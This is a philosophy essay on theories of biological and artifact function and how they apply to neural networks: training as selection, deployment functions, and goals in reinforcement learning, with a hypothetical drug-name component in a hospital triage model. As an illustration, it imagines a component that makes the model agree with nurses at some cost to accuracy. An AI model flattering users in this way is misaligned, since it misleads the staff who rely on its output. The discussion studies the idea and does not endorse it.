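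Bigelow and Pargetter are attracted to a single formula for organisms and artifacts, on which a structure has a function when it has a propensity to be selected because it has the relevant effect. In organisms, this is the propensity to survive in the natural habitat, where natural selection is likely to be at work. In artifacts, people do the selecting, and the function depends on what they want when they choose, not on what the original designer wanted. If a family keeps an old flat iron only because it holds a door open, holding the door open is now its function.

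The formula doesn't specify whose choices count. Burglars tend to take wedding rings because they are small and easy to sell, but this isn't what the rings are for. Bigelow and Pargetter would probably have to limit the formula to an artifact's normal users, much as they limit biological functions to the natural habitat. Piccinini's account already includes this limit, since it defines an artifact's function as a regular contribution to its users' goals. He also thinks a single account for organisms and artifacts is useful because it supports comparisons between nervous systems and computers.

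Dong and Piccinini argued that newly invented artifacts clearly have functions but have no history of selection. Hundertmark and colleagues reply that artifacts may have functions of a different kind from those of organisms, in which case they are not evidence about the functions of hearts. They add that the selected-effects account can cover artifacts anyway, because designers select parts for what they will do and users select tools for particular purposes, often consciously. Another option is Millikan's notion of a derived function, on which an artifact inherits its function from the selection history behind its designer's intentions.

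If a choice made this morning counts as selection, a historical theory of artifacts differs very little from Bigelow and Pargetter's. The historical theory bases a thing's function on what people have chosen it for, whereas theirs bases it on what people are disposed to choose it for. Suppose a machine in a wire factory jams and bends a piece of wire into a perfect paper clip, which lies unnoticed in a scrap bin. Anyone who saw it would pick it up and use it. On Bigelow and Pargetter's theory, it may already have the function of holding paper together. On the historical theory, it gets that function when someone first chooses it for that use, which seems more natural. Piccinini can agree, because the wire contributes to nobody's goals while it is in the bin.

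Archaeological cases also seem to favour historical theories of function, though a forward-looking theory may be able to account for them. Archaeologists have found more than a hundred hollow bronze dodecahedra in the northern provinces of the Roman Empire, and nobody knows what they were for. No one concludes from this that they had no function, or that their function is their present role as museum exhibits. But the missing fact may be what people in Roman times were disposed to choose them for, rather than how the objects came to exist. A forward-looking theory can appeal to such dispositions in the past as easily as in the present.

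### Training as a source of function

Some artifacts have parts that nobody planned or chose. An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable values, called weights. Engineers choose a task, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights until the network does the task well. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that training gives functions to features of the network, much as natural selection gives them to parts of organisms.

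One of Butlin's examples is AlexNet, a program from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories. During training, AlexNet receives an image and assigns a probability to each category. The training algorithm compares the result with the correct label and adjusts the weights to make the right category more probable next time. After enough images, a pattern of activity inside the network might occur mostly when the picture shows a panda, and cause the network to answer "panda". The weights that produce this pattern tend to persist because they lead to right answers. Butlin holds that when a feature persists in this way, its function is to produce the effect that made it persist.

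Training resembles natural selection less closely than this suggests. Natural selection needs rival variants, some of which do better than others, whereas the usual training algorithm adjusts a single network. It calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error, then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it, without trying the alternatives. Still, the weights have their final values because of how they affect the network's answers, which is the part of the comparison that Butlin needs. Weights that never affect the error stay roughly where they started and get no function.

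Most philosophers who apply these ideas to AI want to know what the states inside a network represent. They borrow a theory of animal minds on which a state represents whatever it has the function of carrying information about. If a kind of brain activity helped ancestral frogs reproduce because it carried information about flies, the same activity in today's frogs represents flies.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière apply this theory to language models, which learn to predict the next word in a text. Developers often train these models further to give accurate answers, and internal states that help a model do so then persist because they carry information about the world. More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière think that learning to predict text may sometimes be enough. For example, a model trained only to predict legal moves in a board game may develop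 states that track the pieces, because this helps it predict the next move. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein also appeal to functions that come from a system's causal history.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo has since been more cautious. *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) says it is unclear whether training is genuine learning, or at least learning of a kind that can confer functions. Even if it is, language models learn from texts that people wrote, so their states may have the function of tracking people's descriptions of the world rather than the world itself. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* similarly concludes that the states of a model that has only learned to predict text represent which words tend to occur together, and that further training redirects them towards human beliefs.

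Philosophers disagree about this even though they know in general terms how training works. They know that a state persisted because it improved the model's predictions, but "tracking pandas", "tracking what people call pandas" and "tracking words that occur near 'panda'" may all describe what it did. Selected-effects theorists have a similar problem with frogs, whose ancestors snapped at small dark moving things that were usually flies. So even a complete record of the training might not be enough to identify a single function.

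### Functions that come from deployment

The parts of a network might also get their functions from people, as the parts of a nutcracker do. Hurshman denied this in *Do Opaque Algorithms Have Functions?* (2024), arguing that designers' intentions can give a part a function only if the designers have some belief about how the part works. The engineers who train a large network have no such beliefs about its components, because those components emerge from training.

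Iwan Williams (2026), in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, answers that designers' intentions can give components functions indirectly. ("Etiological" here means historical.) Williams calls these "deployment functions" and defines them at two levels:

1. An AI system has the deployment function of doing G if people design, deploy or use it to do G.
2. A component has the deployment function of doing F if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing F.

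A chatbot that a company uses to answer factual questions therefore has the function of answering them, even if its training only taught it to predict words. If a component helps the chatbot do this by keeping track of dates, that is the component's function, whether or not anyone knows the component exists.

Williams supports this with Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist cracking. The Romans wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, but they could not have known about these structures. Williams concludes that the minerals had the function of forming the plates. Bigelow and Pargetter's hammer supports the same conclusion, since its makers wanted to drive nails and knew nothing about balance.

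The concrete is a good answer to Hurshman, but it also shows how easily a component can get a function. If we describe the concrete's purpose as lasting in the sea, then everything that helps it last has a function, perhaps including seawater that reacts with the concrete and strengthens it. Williams can exclude the seawater because it isn't a component of what the Romans made. The boundary is less clear for a network. A company may run a model together with a search engine, written instructions and a filter for its answers, and the definition doesn't determine which of these belong to the system.

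Williams argues that deployment functions meet three requirements. They allow for malfunction, because people expect the system to behave in a certain way and a component can fail to do its part. They also allow for misrepresentation, because a component can fail to carry the information it has the function of carrying. Functions based on training history meet these two requirements too. The third requirement is relevance to what researchers in mechanistic interpretability want to explain, and Williams thinks only deployment functions meet it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) describe the field as aiming to explain how neural networks work by uncovering their underlying causal mechanisms.

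Williams cites the survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al., 2025) for the field's practical aims, which are to predict how models will fail, reduce faulty behaviour and build models that serve people better. Researchers mostly ask how a component contributes to the task people now use the model for, which may differ from what the component did during training.

The claim about malfunction needs some repair, because the second definition has the same problem with a component that doesn't do F as Cummins's account has with a failing heart. Williams mentions a component's "characteristic contribution", which suggests a solution. What the component usually does could be the standard for judging it when it doesn't do F.

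We can apply this standard to a heart by comparing it with other people's hearts, but copies of a trained network are identical, so a component that fails to respond to a particular message in one copy will normally fail in all of them. We have to compare how the component responds to different messages instead. A component that keeps track of dates in 98% of messages malfunctions in the other 2%, while one that never keeps track of dates doesn't have this function.

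The question is still open. The *Workshop on Functions and Representations in AI Systems*, held by the Center for Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence in Copenhagen in November 2026, included a talk by Williams on doing without historical functions, and keynotes by Marc Artiga on what grounds functions in language models and by Coelho Mollo on whether such systems learn.

### A component that tracks drug names

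A hypothetical case shows how far the theories disagree. A company sells a language model but doesn't disclose its training data. Researchers discover a component in the model that becomes active when a message names a medicine. They test it on 10,000 messages, 1,000 of which name a medicine. The component is active for 960 of these and for 90 of the other 9,000. So when it is active, there is a 91% chance that the message names a medicine (960 out of 1,050).

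A hospital uses the model to sort patients' messages by urgency. The model sorts 90% of messages correctly with the component on and 84% with it off. Later, an advertising firm uses an identical copy to choose which advertisements to show beside people's messages, and the component helps the copy choose advertisements that people click on.

| Account | Function in triage | Change in advertising? |
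|---|---|---|
| Selected effects, counting training as selection | Whatever effect preserved the component in training, which outsiders don't know | No |
| Capraru | Depends on the goals of whatever produced the component | No |
| Cummins | Signalling medicines, relative to an explanation of how the model sorts messages | Yes, if the investigator explains something else |
| Bigelow and Pargetter's survival theory, Walsh, Nanay and Boorse's 1977 theory | None, since the model has no biological fitness | No |
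| Bigelow and Pargetter's general formula | Signalling medicines, if this makes the hospital more likely to choose the model | Yes, since the firm now does the choosing |
| Boorse's 1976 analysis and Piccinini | Helping the hospital's staff to reach their goals | Yes, since the firm has other goals |
| Mossio and colleagues | None, unless the system includes the business that keeps the model running | Perhaps, if a different business does so |
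| Williams | Signalling medicines, as a contribution to triage | Yes, since the system's function is now advertising |

A change of user can change what the component is best described as signalling. On Williams's account, it signals medicines in both places, and only the larger task differs. But suppose that 72 of the 90 apparent false alarms name a vitamin or a herbal supplement. A nurse looking for dangerous combinations of medicines may have no use for these messages, but an advertiser does, because people who mention supplements also buy health products. For the advertiser, the component is best described as signalling health products, and it is right 98% of the time (1,032 out of 1,050).

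When a patient writes about vitamin gummies, the same activity in the same component is therefore a mistake in the hospital and correct at the advertising firm. If representation depends on deployment functions, the component represents medicines in one copy of the model and health products in the other, although the copies are identical.

On a theory based on training, both copies represent the same thing, but we don't know what it is. Suppose the company reveals that the model learned about medicines mostly from the catalogues of online pharmacies, which list supplements beside prescription drugs. The component probably persisted because it helped the model predict catalogue text. Its function would then be to signal things pharmacies sell, and its response to the gummies would be correct even in the hospital. The hospital's staff would have good reason to want this information, but they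 would still say the component makes mistakes in triage.

### What takes the place of survival

A trained network doesn't survive or reproduce as an animal does, so a forward-looking theory needs another criterion to separate the network's functions from its other effects.

Users' goals are the obvious candidate for the basis of function in these cases, and both Piccinini and Williams rely on something like them. One problem is that functions then change whenever users do. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) discusses the strip of two metals that bends with the temperature inside a simple thermostat. The strip's function is to measure temperature because someone put it there to do so, but if we used the thermostat for something else, the strip would seem to lose this function. The essay expresses doubt that such a strip has a function in itself, rather than a function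 for us.

This seems acceptable for thermostats but is more awkward for researchers who study a network before anyone has deployed it. They can appeal to what its designers want, but the designers of a general-purpose model may want it to do almost anything. A component that responds to medicines would then have a function in nearly any task where medicines matter, and saying that it has a function would add little to saying what it does.

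Another apparent problem is that harmful uses confer functions. Suppose a fraudster uses the model to find people who take medicine for dementia, because they may be easier to cheat. Signalling medicines then contributes to fraud, and on Williams's definition this is what the component is for in that deployment. Calling this a function doesn't endorse it, just as saying that the function of a thumbscrew is to cause pain doesn't recommend thumbscrews. Tumours are different because nobody uses them to kill the patient. But "malfunction" is not a reliable label for harmful behaviour in AI systems, because the fraudster's model is working perfectly and would malfunction if it failed to find victims.

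Bigelow and Pargetter's general formula suggests replacing survival with a model's chance of being chosen, kept and copied. This often assigns the same functions as an account based on users' goals, because people tend to keep what helps them. The two approaches differ when something else influences their choice. For example, a component might make the triage model agree with whatever a nurse already thinks. This makes the sorting slightly worse, but the nurses like the model more, and the chance that the hospital renews its contract rises from 0.7 to 0.8. The component has the function of agreeing with nurses if function depends on renewal, but it is a fault if function depends on the nurses' goal of sorting messages correctly.

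Bigelow and Pargetter could object that the nurses aren't choosing the model for its agreeableness, since they don't have agreeableness in mind. This objection preserves the ordinary use of the word but gives up a useful explanation. If hospitals keep renewing agreeable models and dropping blunt ones, their choices explain why agreeable models become common, whatever the nurses think they are choosing.

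The formula also works badly for single components. When a company copies a model, it copies every weight, useful or not. The drug-name component would be in each copy even if it no longer helped anyone, just as everyone's heart makes a sound whether or not doctors listen to it. To say that the component contributes to its own survival, we would have to compare the model with a version that lacks it, and companies rarely choose between two versions that differ in only one component.

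The remaining candidate is a goal of the system's own, which would show in its behaviour. The triage model has no obvious goal of this kind. It reads a message, gives an answer and makes no adjustment if the answer fails to reach anyone. A model that acts over many steps might have one. Suppose the hospital also has a model that books appointments, and that it telephones a clinic when the online form fails and tries a second clinic when the first is full. Like other goal-directed systems, it reaches the same result by different routes and compensates for disturbances. A component that helped it do so would have a function whether or not the hospital wanted the result. This candidate allows for a system whose goals conflict with its users' goals more easily than the other two do.

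Butlin agrees that some AI systems have goals but thinks their training, not their present behaviour, determines which ones do. Butlin contrasts supervised learning, which was used to train AlexNet, with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a system's outputs affect the inputs it receives next, and it learns from rewards rather than correct answers. It therefore has to learn which actions help it get later rewards.

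One method of doing this, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(*s*, *a*) of the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, it corrects the estimate in the direction of this difference:

*R* + γQ(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*)

Here *R* is the immediate reward, Q(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less. For example, opening a door might bring no immediate reward but lead to a room where the best action is worth 10 points. If γ is 0.9 and the estimate for opening the door is still 0, the difference is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so the estimate rises. The system comes to open the door because of what it leads to, and Butlin thinks this is what having a goal involves.

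Butlin then imagines using supervised learning to make another system mimic this one. The mimic learns a list of situations and the right action for each, and it also opens the door. But its own training was not sensitive to what lies behind the door, so Butlin concludes that it has no goals. Butlin says that whether something is an agent depends on its history, "not just on its current dispositions", and likewise that an accidental double of a person would not immediately be an agent.

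This is a more useful example than the accidental double, because engineers can train one network to imitate another. It also seems to favour forward-looking theories, at least if the imitation is perfect. If someone moves the reward to another room and both systems find it, there seems to be little gain in saying that only one was looking for it. If the mimic keeps opening the old door while the original learns to stop, they differ in their present dispositions, and a forward-looking theory can say that only the original has the goal. Butlin could answer that a trained system may have lost the ability to learn, as many have by the time people use them, so both would keep opening the old door. But then it is less clear that even the original still has the reward as its goal.

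### Training history as evidence

A difference in history often indicates a difference in dispositions that nobody has tested. A mimic trained on records of another system's behaviour may match it in every situation the records cover but behave quite differently elsewhere. Someone who knows how each system was trained has a reason to look for the difference and may know where to look.

The same is true of the drug-name component. Suppose the hospital is in Boston and has tested the model only on its own patients' messages. If the training data came mostly from American sources, the component may respond well to "acetaminophen" but poorly to "paracetamol", the British name for the same medicine. If the data ended in 2024, it may miss medicines released later. The hospital might notice neither weakness until a British tourist took an overdose or a doctor prescribed something new. Since the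 company hasn't disclosed its data, the staff can't predict these failures from the model's history. They would have to think of the possibility and test long lists of drug names.

Williams is right that interpretability researchers judge success by a model's present use, but their concerns may depend on history more than Williams suggests. One of the aims Williams cites is predicting how a model will fail, and training history can be some of the best evidence for such predictions. That doesn't make history part of the definition of function, just as a doctor's interest in a patient's past illnesses doesn't make them part of the definition of health.

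Researchers may do best to track both what a component did in training and what people now use it for, whichever they call its function. In the hospital, someone who knows only that the component is supposed to signal medicines would see its response to vitamin gummies as random error. Someone who also knows about the pharmacy catalogues can predict that it will respond to sun cream and sticking plasters too.
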